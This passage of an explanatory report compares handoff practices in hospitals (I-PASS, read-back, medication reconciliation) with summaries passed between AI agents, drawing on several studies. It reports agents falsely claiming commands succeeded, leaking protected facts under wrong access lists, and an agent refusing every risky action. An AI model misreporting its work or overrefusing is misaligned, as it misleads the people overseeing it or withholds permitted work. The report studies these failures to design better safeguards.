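Zeng's agents had to keep everything, but most handoffs are summaries. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested formats for this harder task in *Facts Without Rules*. In 36 invented workplace scenarios, an agent summarized a conversation for another agent. Some facts in the conversation came with a limit on their use, such as "for the coordinator only", or a caution, such as "not confirmed". An AI judge scored how well the summary preserved each limit or caution, from 0 (missing) to 1 (fully kept).

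| Model | Ordinary prose | Template with sections | Typed data fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

The sectioned template helped one model a lot and made no difference to the other two. Typed fields, the most rigid format, did worse than the template with all three models, even though they produced much longer messages. Rigid formats similarly hurt the performance of Zeng's weak model at the first step.

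A tight word limit hurt the summaries more than any choice of format did. When summaries could have only 25 words, the scores for restrictions fell to between 0.56 and 0.69, while the scores for plain facts stayed at 0.97 or higher. The agents kept facts such as the meeting time but often dropped restrictions such as who was allowed to know it. Changing the heading above a restriction from "context" to "instructions" made little difference, moving the scores by no more than 0.07 in either direction.

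### A false entry in the right place

Zeng tested whether structure protects against mistakes by inserting an error into chains of weak models. After the third handoff, a program replaced the name of the person responsible for a task with a plausible name that appeared nowhere in the brief. Zeng then ran the remaining three handoffs twice, once from the altered message and once from the original. The test was possible in 164 of 200 chains because the weak model had already lost the right name in the others.

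The wrong name survived to the end in 83% to 100% of the chains, depending on the format. In the undamaged versions, the right name survived in 86% to 100%. The agents passed on a false name about as reliably as a true one. Exact prose, the best format for keeping facts, kept the wrong name every time. Labeled lines lost it most often, but only because that format was the most likely to lose any fact.

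Zeng found no evidence that the mistake spread to the other eleven facts, though for ordinary prose the data can't rule out a loss of up to 13 points.

The agents in this experiment could not have spotted the error, because nothing else in the brief depended on the name and their instructions were to pass the brief on, not to question it. The result might have been different with an error that contradicted something else in the message, or with a chain of strong models, but Zeng tested neither. Strong models would probably have passed on the wrong name even more reliably, since they kept nearly everything else.

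Wang and colleagues ran into the same problem with a field meant to protect information, which listed the people allowed to see each fact. When the lists were correct, agents running on GPT-5-mini revealed a protected fact in none of 48 tests. When the researchers reversed the lists, so that the fields were filled in but wrong, the agents revealed it in 44 of 48. The correct lists came from the researchers' answer key, which a real system would not have. With mistakes in 5% of the entries, the agents leaked a protected fact in two of 48 tests, and with mistakes in 30%, they did so in eleven.

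A format can therefore remind the sender to include an item, show the receiver that one is missing, and help a weak model keep each fact in the right place. It can't show that an entry is false. The emergency doctor who confused two pregnant women could have filled in every part of I-PASS for the wrong woman.

### A short template for AI handoffs

For an AI agent, a handoff template could have six fields. The examples come from the online shop with the double charges.

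| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Stop | Do not release the fix. It needs a load test, which the engineer must approve. Until then, prepare the test. |
| 2. Request and limits, copied exactly | "Find out why we sometimes charge people twice and fix it. Don't touch the live database." |
| 3. Findings, each with its source and time | The bank took 40 seconds to reply before the 02:14 double charge (payment log, read today at 10:30). |
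| 4. Unconfirmed or unexplained | Both double charges happened during the nightly backup. This may be a coincidence. |
| 5. Next steps, and who does each one | Test agent: reproduce the fault with a slow bank. Engineer: decide on the load test. |
| 6. If-then plans | If a slow bank alone doesn't cause the fault, repeat the test during a backup. |

The stop field comes first because it changes how the receiver should read everything else. I-PASS begins with how ill the patient is for the same reason. The field contains the four parts of a blocker that Sun and colleagues identified, and its wording should be blunt. When Wang and colleagues attached "use discretion" to a private fact, GPT-5-mini revealed the fact in 35 of 48 tests, compared with two when the instruction was "do not disclose".

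The second field holds the user's own words. *Lost in Context Compaction* found that constraints survived far better in a separate list than in ordinary summaries. Software can copy this field from one handoff to the next, so no model has to rewrite it.

Bishop and colleagues provide the most direct support for including sources in the third field. They took 13 unfinished tasks, each with a computer log and a report by the person who had been doing the work, and built a system that combined the two and recorded where every fact came from. Its reports contained substantially less misinformation than those of an AI model that simply summarized both, and by the researchers' estimate were about as useful. However, nobody tried to resume a task from either kind of report. The system also reconciled conflicting facts and dropped outdated ones, so the reduction in misinformation can't be credited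 to the source labels alone.

The fourth field keeps information that a tidy summary would leave out. Under the 25-word limit in *Facts Without Rules*, words such as "probably" and "not confirmed" scored only 0.48 with GPT-5-mini and 0.38 with DeepSeek-R1-32B. The field also gives the sender a place to record a detail that doesn't make sense yet, as Liu's longer notes did. It should allow free text, because Bishop and colleagues found that people's reports contained a lot of strategic advice that the study's measures of the task's state did not capture.

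Next steps and if-then plans have separate fields because senders often leave out the plans. The evidence that a prompt helps comes from hospitals that introduced it together with training. In the 32-hospital study, the share of handoffs with high-quality written contingency plans rose from 24% to 73%. *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit*, a small audit at a Sudanese teaching hospital, credits daily reminders and visual prompts with keeping staff focused on the format. The equivalent for an agent would be software that sends back to the sender any handoff with an empty field.

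A field with nothing to report should contain the word "none", as in the Argentine trial. Agents don't reliably add a warning unprompted. When Wang and colleagues removed the limits from a conversation and read 40 of the resulting handoffs, only three contained any caution about the private fact.

For strong models, these fields can be plain headings over ordinary sentences, with an instruction to copy names and numbers exactly. Zeng advises choosing the format for the weakest model in the chain, so a long chain that includes a very small model may do better with fixed JSON headings. Either way, a tight word limit would undo much of the benefit.

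No experiment has tested these six fields together. The fifth could prompt a model to invent a plan, a risk that *Prune the Summary, Not the History* describes, so the person or agent filling it in should mark each step as requested by the user, already decided, or only suggested.

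## Reading the message back

Hospitals check whether the receiver has understood a message by having them repeat it (read-back) or restate it in their own words (receiver synthesis). Filling in every field of a form doesn't show the sender whether the receiver has understood it.

### One telephone call

Suppose a hospital laboratory measures a man's hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, at 5.9 grams per deciliter. A result that low often calls for a transfusion, so the laboratory treats it as critical and phones the ward. Ohio State Labs' policy, *ADMIN 24*, allows 20 minutes to make the call.

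Ohio State Labs' staff sheet *Critical Lab Values* (2025) sets out the steps of the call. The nurse has a pen and notepad ready and answers with their name and credentials. The technician reads out the patient's name, record number and result. The nurse confirms that they are responsible for the patient, then reads the information back.

On this call, the nurse has swapped two digits and reads back "nine point five". The technician compares that with the number on the screen and corrects the nurse. The nurse changes the note and reads the number back again. The technician confirms it and records in the test report that the read-back took place.

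The same steps would catch a misheard name, a missing digit in the record number, or a nurse who had opened another patient's chart. But the nurse has to read from the written note, because if they repeat the number from memory, they may say 5.9 after writing 9.5.

Suppose someone put this man's label on another patient's tube of blood. The technician's screen shows the other patient's result under his name, and both people on the phone agree about it. Or suppose fluid from a drip may have diluted the sample, but the technician doesn't mention it, so the nurse has no warning to repeat.

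The technician may also say "yes" to 9.5 while looking up the next ward's number. Air traffic controllers call this a hearback error. The receiver has read the message back, but the mistake goes uncorrected because the sender wasn't listening.

### How many mistakes read-back finds

*Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information* (Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues, 2004) describes a practice borrowed from aviation, where pilots must repeat controllers' instructions. At three health care organizations, laboratory staff asked the people they phoned to repeat each critical result. They found and corrected 29 errors in 822 calls (3.5%). Asking for the read-back and listening to it took an average of 12.8 seconds per call, or about six minutes of phone time for each error found.

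Physicians had the highest error rate, with 6 errors in 95 calls, or 6.3% (the paper prints it as 5%). Everyone else made 23 errors in 727 calls, or 3.2%. With only six errors among the physicians, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The 29 errors are only those that laboratory staff noticed. If they noticed nine out of ten wrong read-backs, they missed about three more. If they noticed only half, they missed another 29, and the true error rate was about 7%. The study also had no comparison group of calls without read-back. Some of the 29 mistakes might have been caught anyway, for example when a doctor looked up the result on a computer, and nobody knows how many would have harmed a patient.

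Within a few years, nearly every laboratory in one large American survey was using read-back. CAP Today's *Study findings in brief* (2008) reports on 3,545 critical results from 121 institutions, where 96% of calls included a read-back. Only about half the institutions gave staff a standard script. The 96% figure measures how often receivers repeated the results, not how carefully callers listened.

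The practice is less common elsewhere. *Critical values notification*, a 2015 survey of laboratories in Nigeria, found that only 9 of the 38 that phoned critical results had a read-back policy. More laboratories sent the results by hand than by phone, which avoids mishearing but takes longer.

Reaching someone who can read the result back is often the harder part. In *Improving Critical Value Read-Back Failure Rate by Modifying the Notification Procedure*, Harris, Leech and colleagues counted a failure whenever the appropriate doctor had not read back the result within a set time. At first, 49.5% of 301 results failed the five-minute limit. The hospital then had the laboratory first call the doctor who had most recently written a note, instead of the doctor who had admitted the patient. The five-minute failure rate fell to 31.3% of 201 results, but the 30-minute rate did not change significantly.

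These failures are delays, so they aren't directly comparable with Barenfanger's 3.5%. But they suggest that a hospital with perfect read-backs could still have a larger problem in its list of whom to call. An AI agent could have the same problem if it asks the wrong person for approval, even if that person reads the request back correctly.

Some hospitals use call centers or automatic alerts to reach doctors faster. The US CDC's *Effective practices for the timely and accurate reporting of laboratory testing*, a review completed in 2012, estimated that a call center would be faster than the usual method about 89% of the time, and an automatic alert about 62% of the time. An automatic alert removes the risk of mishearing, but when a doctor acknowledges it, the laboratory learns only that the alert arrived. Call center staff may not be able to answer a doctor's questions about the result,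 in which case the doctor has to wait while someone finds the right person in the laboratory.

### What the rules require in 2026

The Joint Commission's 2004 goals included reading back critical results, according to Relias Media's *Complying with JCAHO's read-back requirement*. Until the end of 2025, the Commission's hospital standards required staff to record and read back any verbal order or verbal report of a critical result before acting on it.

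The Joint Commission's *Prepublication Standards* (2025) list that rule as deleted from January 1, 2026. The stated reason is that a more direct requirement has replaced it or that it has moved to guidance. *Accreditation 360* (2025), the Joint Commission's webinar about the changes, explains that "moved to guidance" means the details are now in the guide that Joint Commission inspectors use. The webinar also lists three remaining requirements for verbal orders in hospitals, none of which mentions read-back. They cover keeping verbal medication orders to a minimum, who may accept verbal orders, and how doctors must date and sign them.

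The new goal for critical results in the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025) doesn't mention reading the message back either. Hospitals must define which results are critical, who reports them to whom and how quickly, and then check whether the reports are on time. For handoffs, the goals require that the giver and receiver have a chance to discuss the patient, but they don't require a particular format.

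A hospital that stopped doing read-backs because of this change could still break another organization's rules. The College of American Pathologists also accredits laboratories, and it requires staff who communicate critical results verbally to ask for a read-back and record it, according to its rule as quoted in an October 2025 Ohio State Labs sheet.

### Closed loops in an emergency

Emergency teams use a similar check, called closed-loop communication, for spoken orders. *Effect of blindfolding the lead resuscitator on frequency of closed-loop communication*, a randomized pilot study in veterinary resuscitation training, defines it as three steps. The sender asks a named person to do something, that person acknowledges the request aloud, and the sender confirms hearing the acknowledgment.

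Researchers disagree about whether the third part is necessary. *Teamwork Training With a Multiplayer Game in Health Care* found that players usually confirmed a request but the requester usually didn't reply, and it did not consider the reply strictly necessary. The need for a reply probably depends on the message. If a doctor asks for a blanket and a nurse answers "blanket", silence does little harm, because everyone will soon see what arrives. If the nurse repeats a drug dose, silence could mean that the dose is right or that the doctor didn't hear.

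The review *Non-technical skills and teamwork in trauma* reports that closed-loop communication is associated with faster work during resuscitation. Experienced teams may both work faster and communicate better, so the association doesn't show that closing the loop makes a team faster. The review compares the method to the marks on a WhatsApp message that show whether it has been sent, received and seen. The sender can't tell whether a message marked as seen has been understood until the other person replies.

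Teams rarely close the loop in full. *The use of specific coordination behaviours to manage information processing* observed trauma teams in simulations and with real patients. Closed-loop exchanges made up a small share of what they said, and a significantly smaller share with real patients than in simulations. Teams may therefore close the loop less often at work than their training suggests. Team members confirmed messages often, but most of these confirmations were just "yes" or "OK". A nurse who misheard a dose can still say "OK", so that reply doesn't show that the message was understood.

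Students in *Interprofessional Paediatric High-Fidelity Simulation Training* had more basic problems. Some shouted incomplete drug orders into the room, and others didn't say clearly who should carry out their orders. But one exchange shows how a reply can improve a decision. The student leader asked how often to give epinephrine. A nursing student suggested every three to five minutes and asked what the leader thought. Another student pointed out that it was still too early for the next dose, an objection that a strict read-back would not have allowed.

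Teams also have to decide what to read back, because they don't have time to repeat everything. *Introducing standardized "readbacks" to improve patient safety in surgery*, a survey of 92 surgical staff, identified this choice as one of the greatest obstacles to a training program. Laboratories have an easier task because they can list their critical results in advance. These made up a median of 2% of results in the 121-institution survey.

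### Repeating a plan and understanding it

Read-back works well for a number because only one answer is right, but someone can repeat every word of a plan and still not know what to do.

In the earlier example of the man with chest pain, the day doctor says to repeat the heart tests in six hours, or at once if the pain gets worse. The night doctor could repeat that sentence perfectly without understanding it. In a synthesis, the night doctor might say, "He's comfortable, so I'll let him sleep and repeat the tests in the morning." The day doctor would then know that the night doctor hadn't understood the six-hour deadline.

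Synthesis, in which the receiver summarizes the handoff, is less reliable than read-back for checking exact details. A night doctor may summarize the plan well without saying the metoprolol dose aloud, so the day doctor can't tell whether the night doctor wrote it down correctly. A careful handoff therefore uses synthesis for the plan and read-back for the few numbers that could cause harm if wrong.

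In practice, doctors often skip the synthesis. Tufts, Damron and Flesher (2020), in *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff*, checked handoffs by pediatric trainees in West Virginia who already used I-PASS. After the introduction of an electronic handoff tool, only 25% of handoffs included a synthesis. Retraining raised this to 37%. The trainees did follow part of the format, since they included contingency plans in 87% of handoffs before retraining and 93% afterward. Only illness severity was rarer than synthesis, at 13% both times.

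Training at a Sudanese hospital seems to have made receivers less likely, at first, to summarize the handoff they had heard. *Evaluating the Quality of Patient Handoff Communication in the Department of Medicine* found that they did so in 37.8% of 37 handoffs before the training and 2.7% of 74 handoffs after it. Meanwhile, the share of handoffs in which the sender gave a summary statement rose from 10.8% to 93.2%. Doctors may have concentrated on filling in the new checklist. A third audit found high or full compliance in nearly all areas, so the drop may have been temporary.

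Doctors can learn to do it consistently, as those in the Argentine trial of I-PASS did.

Telephone read-back probably reached 96% partly because one person's job is to ask for it and record it. In a shift handoff, the receiver is supposed to offer the synthesis at the end, when the sender wants to go home. A day doctor who asked "What will you do if his pain comes back?" would be prompting the receiver, as the laboratory technician does.

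### A comprehension test for AI agents

Exact repetition is of little use when one AI agent sends text to another, because the receiver can't mishear it. If a message might arrive incomplete, ordinary software can compare the sent and received copies character by character. But an assistant that takes spoken instructions can mishear "fifteen" as "fifty", so it should read back amounts and names as a nurse would.

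Models are also very good at repeating unsupported information, such as the false name in Zeng's experiment. A perfect read-back would not show whether the facts were true or whether the receiver would use them properly.

A read-back could also have missed the problem in the vendor example from Sun and colleagues, where the receiving agent acknowledged the missing approval but still asked to send the summary. The sender would have exposed the problem by asking "What will you do next?" rather than "Is the approval in place?", which the agent would have answered correctly.

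A better test is to ask the receiver what it will do first, what it must not do, and how its plan would change if a particular fact were different. For the online shop with the double charges, the test might look like this.

| Question | Good answer | Answer that reveals a problem |
|---|---|---|
| What will you do first? | Prepare the load test and ask the engineer to approve it | Release the fix |
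| What must you not do yet? | Release the fix, because the load test hasn't been run | Nothing, though a load test would be useful |
| If the engineer approves the load test, what then? | Run it. The fix still has to wait for the result | Release the fix, since the engineer has approved it |
| If the engineer allows one read-only query on the live database, what then? | Run that query and nothing else there | Refuse, or start using the live database freely |

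An agent could answer the first two questions by copying from the handoff. The last two are harder to answer that way, because the handoff doesn't describe either event. They also test for opposite mistakes. An agent that refuses every risky action would pass the second question and fail the fourth.

The receiver should answer before it gets any tool that can change something. If an answer is wrong, the sender should correct both the receiver and the handoff. Otherwise the next agent to read the handoff may make the same mistake.

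Someone also has to know the right answers. An agent handing work to another agent can compare the answers with its own plan, but an agent about to go through compaction won't be there afterward. Software could ask the same questions just before and just after compaction, and use the earlier answers to check the later ones. If the agent first says it must not delete any emails, then says after compaction that it will start deleting with the promotions folder, the summary has left out the rule.

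People and agents can use the same questions with each other. Before starting, the agent could tell the engineer that it will look for the fault in the logs and code, leave the live database alone, and check back if the logs aren't enough. An engineer who forgot to mention last year's failed fix might remember it then. When the agent reports back, the engineer could ask, "So I can release this tonight?" and the agent could reply that the load test is still missing.

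This test is a proposal with two obvious weaknesses. Senders ask about what they think is important, so the test won't reveal the odd log entry that nobody has understood yet. An agent may also give the right answer now and do something else three hours later, so passing the test doesn't justify removing a permission check on releasing the fix.

### Letting a third party ask the questions

If something else can spot the gaps in a message, the receiver doesn't have to restate it. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) built AgentAsk, a small model that reads each message between two agents and either lets it through or sends a short question to one of the agents.

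The AgentAsk study first audited 824 execution logs from teams of AI agents and sorted the message errors into four types. Later tests measured how often a single question from AgentAsk resolved errors of each type.

| Type | What goes wrong | Share of errors in the audit | Settled by one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal corruption | A wrong value or badly formed result is passed on as correct | 36.8% | 75.4% |
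| Data gap | A necessary detail is missing | 29.1% | 82.5% |
| Referential drift | The agents use one name for different things, or different names for one thing | 27.3% | 58.3% |
| Capability gap | The work goes to an agent that isn't suited to it | 6.8% | 49.5% |

Repeating the message exactly would reveal almost none of these errors, because the repetition would have the same missing details and wrong values. Restating it in other words might expose referential drift, because the receiver would have to say which customer or file it thinks the message refers to. Catching the other types of error requires someone to ask about information outside the message.

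The percentages in the last column are less impressive than they look. An error counted as settled if AgentAsk classified another question as unnecessary, which doesn't prove that the answer was right.

The more important measure is whether the agents solved more problems. Lin and colleagues added AgentAsk to four existing multi-agent systems and tested them on mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Average scores rose by 3.29 to 3.45 percentage points, or by 4.40 to 4.69 points when GPT-5, a much larger model, asked the questions instead.

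The paper's summary lists a gain of "up to 4.69%" beside added time and cost of less than 10%, but the two figures come from different models. On one set of school mathematics problems, GPT-5's questions made the system 29% slower and 34% more expensive, while those from AgentAsk, a small model, made it 8% slower and 4.9% more expensive. Accuracy rose from 93.26% to 95.10% with GPT-5 and to 94.86% with AgentAsk, so AgentAsk was the better value.

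AgentAsk worked in large part because it was trained not to ask unnecessary questions. Training rewarded questions that settled the matter and penalized those that needed a follow-up, with a further penalty for asking too often. On one programming test, the system scored 79.04% without any questions and 83.55% with the fully trained version. A version trained only on whether the final answer was right scored 79.66% and made the system 23% slower. A hospital that required read-back for every sentence might also lose time for little gain in accuracy.

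Some of the gain may have come from giving the agents another chance to think rather than from the questions themselves, and the main comparisons don't separate the two effects. The agents also ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model, and worked on short problems with known answers. A stronger model might leave fewer gaps for AgentAsk to find, and a task lasting days would give it many more messages to inspect.

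### When the receiver understands a wrong message

A receiver who understands a message well enough to pass a comprehension test can still be worse off for having understood it. In *Beyond Final Accuracy*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three agents answer each question separately, then showed each agent another's work and let it revise its own answer. They looked at pairs in which one agent was right and the other was wrong. The results below are for Qwen3-4B, a small model, on medical exam questions.

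| What the agent saw before revising | Wrong answers it corrected | Right answers it kept |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 7% | 98% |
| The other agent's answer | 39% | 80% |
| The other agent's answer and full reasoning | 80% | 42% |

Fuller messages were more persuasive whether or not they were right. When an agent with the right answer read a wrong argument with its full reasoning, it abandoned its answer more than half the time. A model twice the size did little better, keeping 47% of its right answers. Estimated accuracy over all questions rose only from 70.3% with nothing new to 70.9% with full reasoning, because the corrections and new mistakes nearly canceled out.

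When Li and colleagues also told receivers to verify messages in a structured way, the receivers kept more of their right answers but corrected fewer of their wrong ones. An agent told to be suspicious of handoffs will therefore reject some good advice along with the bad. The instruction gave the receivers no new evidence about which argument was right.

A receiver may also report in good faith that it has finished something it hasn't done. *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested commands that normally ask the user a question, such as whether to go ahead with a deletion. Many agent systems run commands with nobody there to answer. In 18 of 156 cases (11.5%), the command then reported success without doing what was asked. The researchers chose commands that ask questions, so the rate for all commands would be much lower.

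In the shop, the second agent might try to clear the test database, receive a success code and reply "test database cleared". It would repeat that message if asked, but the first agent would learn more by asking how many orders are left in the database. When Yang and colleagues gave agents a tool that showed them what a command was waiting for, false claims of success across five models fell from 34 to 9.

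## Checking the handoff against the source record

Suppose 5 of every 100 drug entries are wrong before a doctor hands them over, and the receiver mishears another 3. Perfect read-back corrects only the 3, because both people agree about the other 5. Finding those 5 requires evidence from outside the conversation, such as a pharmacy's record of the drugs it dispensed.

The evidence used to check a handoff must not already contain the same mistake. When an emergency doctor confused two pregnant women, the doctor's note would have matched the handoff, so asking either woman what had happened to her would have been a better check.

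### Comparing drug lists

Hospitals make this kind of comparison most systematically with drugs. In medication reconciliation, someone compares the drugs a patient was taking before a move with the drugs ordered after it, and checks whether each difference is intentional. Hospital accreditors in the United States and Canada require it.

Suppose a woman takes a blood thinner and a cholesterol drug at home. The hospital stops the blood thinner before an operation and replaces the cholesterol drug with a similar one. If her doctor writes the discharge prescription from the hospital's current drug list, the prescription will omit the blood thinner, which nobody restarted. She may also take both cholesterol drugs, since she still has the old one at home.

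In *Effect of an Electronic Medication Reconciliation Intervention on Adverse Drug Events* (2019), Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues tested software designed to prevent such slips. They randomly chose two of four hospital units in Montreal to use it and followed 3,491 patients. The software retrieved the drugs that pharmacies had dispensed to each patient in the past three months and showed them alongside the patient's hospital drugs. Doctors could not finish a discharge prescription until they had chosen to continue, change or stop each drug, and they had to give a reason for changing or stopping one.

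| Outcome | With the software | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| At least one unintended discrepancy | 26.4% | 56.0% |
| A home drug left out | 7.9% | 42.9% |
| Two drugs of the same type | 2.4% | 10.1% |
| An unintended dose change | 19.8% | 22.5% |
| Harm from a drug within 30 days | 4.6% | 4.0% |

The software greatly reduced missing and duplicate drugs but made no significant difference to dose changes or harm. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of harm were nearly identical in the two groups (odds ratio 0.97). The 95% confidence interval ran from a two-thirds reduction in the odds to an increase of almost half, so the trial can't rule out a large benefit.

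Other results make a large benefit from reconciliation less likely. Patients with more discrepancies were not significantly more likely to come to harm, but each new drug that doctors added raised the odds of harm by 9%. Reconciliation can confirm that a doctor meant to prescribe a new drug, but the drug may still make the patient ill. Some discrepancies may also have been harmless, and community pharmacists or family doctors may have corrected others in time.

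The drop in discrepancies is probably somewhat exaggerated too. The researchers counted a missing home drug as an error if the hospital record didn't show that anyone had stopped it. A doctor in the usual-care group who deliberately stopped a drug without recording it would therefore have added to the error count. The software made doctors record these decisions, so part of the drop came from better record-keeping.

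Pharmacists can do more than compare medication lists. In a 2006 trial summarized by AHRQ PSNet, pharmacists reviewed the medications of nearly 100 patients, counseled them and made follow-up calls. Only 1% of these patients had preventable harm from a drug, compared with 11% of the control group. But the group was so small that 1% is one patient, and the overall rate of drug harm was similar in the two groups.

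A much larger trial found no significant reduction in unplanned hospital returns. *Pharmacist-Led Discharge Care to Reduce Postdischarge Health Care Utilization* (Pevnick, Kennelty and colleagues, 2026) randomized 6,478 hospital stays of older patients, most of whom took many drugs. Pharmacists gave half of the patients a package that included a drug review, reconciliation at discharge and a follow-up call. Within 30 days, 25.6% of these patients had made an unplanned return to a hospital, compared with 26.4% of the others. Hospital returns are a cruder measure than drug harm, however, and both groups were supposed to have their drugs reconciled on admission. Almost a third of the usual-care patients also had them reconciled at discharge. The trial therefore mostly tested whether a second check helps patients who have already had one.

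The package did seem to help one group, patients who scored low on a measure of how well they understood and took their drugs. Their rate of unplanned returns to the same hospital was 18.3% with the package and 28.8% without it. The researchers had planned this comparison, but pharmacy staff recorded the score more often for patients who got the package, which left 349 low scorers in that group and 240 in the other. The two sets of low scorers may therefore have differed in more than the care they received.

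Developers of AI agents could run into the same problem. Halving the mismatches between summaries and logs won't help agents finish more tasks if most of the mismatches are harmless or a later step would have caught them.

### Marking copied text

Reconciliation suits drugs because each one is a separate item that someone can look up. Free text is harder to check this way, so some record systems track how it got into the note. Healthcare IT News' *EHRs are overflowing with copy-and-paste records, JAMA study shows* describes an update to Epic, a widely used American record system. The update logs whether each character in a note was typed, imported or copied, and the San Francisco figures for copied text came from this log. Epic hides this information by default, but clinicians can choose to see it.

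The log records how text entered a note, not whether the text is true. In the case of the woman who never received heparin, the system would have marked the heparin line as copied in the second team's notes, which might have prompted someone to check the drug record. But in the first intern's note, the same line would have counted as typed, although nobody had ordered the drug.

ECRI, an American patient safety organization, published a toolkit on copying in February 2016, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Health IT Safe Practices*. The toolkit's four recommendations are to make copied text easy to identify, make its source available to readers, train staff, and monitor how they copy.

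The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) followed with a study of how clinicians copy text, which AHRQ PSNet's *Examining the Copy and Paste Function* dates to January 2017. Miliard's *NIST weighs in on EHR copy-and-paste safety* reports that NIST agreed with ECRI about identifying copied text and its source. NIST also wanted systems to highlight text as a user selects it, so that nobody copies half a statement by accident, and to have a way to confirm that the clinician has read and edited what they pasted. It wanted readers to be able to see who copied the text, what they changed and when, but only on request, because it feared that showing all this by default would overwhelm them.

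That fear is reasonable when half of a note is copied. But a display that readers have to open mainly helps those who already suspect a problem. The emergency doctor whose patient had a false history of "PE" had no reason to look until the patient denied ever having a clot. A compromise would be to show the age of copied statements that go out of date quickly, such as examination findings, and hide the age of the others.

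There is little sign that the recommendations changed what clinicians do. In the Oregon intensive care units that Grattan's team studied, trainees copied a larger share of their notes in 2022 than in 2017. Corby and colleagues interviewed clinicians at the same university in 2023 and found that most had learned about copying informally from colleagues, although ECRI had asked for training. Students got conflicting advice from their supervisors. The researchers thought one policy for a whole health system would be hard to write because specialties use copying so differently. Neither study tested the recommendations, so they may still work in a hospital that follows them.

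Geisinger, another American health system, went further and banned staff from copying free text without noting its original author, date and time. Healthcare IT News gives no figures on whether errors fell.

### Merging a person's report with a system log

Bishop and colleagues built a more ambitious check, a system that merges a person's report with a computer log. To test it, they had 13 students play a simple game set in a hospital. Each student had ten minutes to help five patients by fetching items and carrying messages between rooms, with a memory puzzle halfway through as a distraction. No one could finish in that time. The students then had five minutes to write a report that would let someone else take over.

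The log recorded every room the student entered and every item they picked up or delivered, but not the conversations in which patients explained what they needed. The researchers designed the game this way so that neither the log nor the student's report would be complete.

Their software turned both sources into short factual statements, such as "Lily is in Room 1". It marked each statement as confirmed by both sources, found in only one, or in conflict, and kept both versions when they conflicted. Next it removed statements that later events had made outdated. For example, if the log showed that Lily had received her medicine, the software deleted the statement that she needed it. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, then wrote the final report.

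To score the reports, the researchers estimated how much searching each would save the next player. They also added up a misinformation cost for false statements, based on the effort needed to find out the truth. A false statement about a patient's need, for instance, added 30 units. The figures below are medians.

| Report | Misinformation cost | Search effort saved |
|---|---|---|
| Student's own report | 135.67 | 158.87 |
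| Log alone | 0 | Significantly less than the merged report |
| Log and student's report, merged | 45.67 | 548.64 |
| Direct summary of both by the same small model | 180.0 | Not significantly different from the merged report |

The direct summary's misinformation score was about four times that of the merged report. The small model repeated the students' mistakes and added made-up details. The merged report still contained some of the students' mistakes, because the log didn't record what patients said and so couldn't be used to check the students' memories of it.

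Whether the student's report was worth including depends on how much harm a false statement does. The researchers calculated a combined cost by adding the searching left for the next player to three times the misinformation cost. The log alone had a lower median combined cost than the merged report (274.70 compared with 370.21). They chose the factor of three by hand and did not base their conclusions on it. But a team handing over something dangerous might reasonably choose a factor at least that high, and would then have to ask whether a person's unconfirmed memories belong in the main report.

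The search effort is only an estimate because no one continued the game from these reports. The game's log was also always accurate, but a real log can record a success that never happened, as happened with some of the commands Yang's team tested.

The advantage over a direct summary disappeared when the researchers repeated the comparison with GPT-5.6-terra, a much stronger model from 2026. Its direct summaries had a median combined cost of 203.20, lower than the 233.20 when it wrote from the merged facts. Misinformation added nothing to the median report's cost in either case. The stronger model could work out how the log and the student's report were related without the merging step.

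A team with a strong model therefore has little reason to build such a system just to reduce errors, at least on a task this small. The structure still helps with a cheap model, since reports that GPT-4.1-mini wrote from the merged facts saved nearly as much search effort as the stronger model's direct summaries.

The structured method also records each disagreement, whereas a model that settles a conflict in one step may leave no trace of it. In the version Bishop and colleagues tested, however, that record stayed inside the software. The final reports did not show which statements came from the log, which came from the student and which were in dispute, so on this point they would have been no more useful to a receiver than a direct summary.

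### When the log and the report disagree

Suppose the engineer at the online shop spends an afternoon on the double charges, then hands the task back to the agent with a short report written from memory. The agent also has the day's logs.

| In the engineer's report | In the logs | What the handoff should contain |
|---|---|---|
| The bank was slow before the 02:14 double charge | The bank took 40 seconds to reply | The bank took 40 seconds to reply before the 02:14 double charge. Confirmed by the payment log |
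| Version 41 of the fix is on the test server | Version 42 replaced it at 16:40 | Version 42 is on the test server (deployment log, 16:40) |
| The load test passed | The only load test stopped with an error at 15:24 | Conflict: the engineer reports a pass, but the log shows a failure. Do not release the fix until someone settles this |
| The bank said by phone that it will be slow again tonight | Nothing | Unverified: the engineer reports that the bank expects to be slow tonight |

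For each statement in the handoff, the agent should ask whether the log would show it if it were true. The deployment log lists every installation on the test server, so the agent can look up which version is there and correct the handoff's line about it without asking anyone.

The load test is less clear. The engineer may have misremembered, or may have repeated the test on a laptop whose activity isn't in the log. The agent should keep both versions and ask the engineer. Until it gets an answer, it should treat the test as not passed, because an unnecessary second test does much less harm than releasing a broken fix.

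The log doesn't include phone calls, so the lack of an entry isn't evidence that the call didn't happen. If the agent deleted the bank's warning as unsupported, it could miss a chance to watch the fault happen that night. It should pass the warning on, labeled as based on the engineer's account.

The same question applies in hospitals. Nurses record each dose of heparin they give, so an empty drug record is strong evidence that the woman with cancer received none. The man with the false "PE" might have been treated at another hospital, so a chart with no sign of a clot would not have proved he never had one, and someone had to ask him.

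Some of what people write in a handoff is advice, which a log can't confirm or contradict. On average, 35% of the clauses in the students' reports were advice like this, such as a tip to focus on one patient at a time. Bishop and colleagues, whose software left most of it out, suggest keeping such comments word for word in a separate section marked as unverified. That section could hold the engineer's memory of the fix that failed last year.

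Current agents are not good at leaving a question open. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 cases from real hospital records, with questions such as whether staff had followed a protocol. The agents could answer yes or no, or report that data were missing or the case was medically ambiguous. The best system was right 76.1% of the time. Every system was more likely to answer yes or no when it should have held back than to hold back when the record contained an answer. An agent that sorts conflicts between a log and a report will therefore probably mark too many as resolved.

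### Whether a citation proves support

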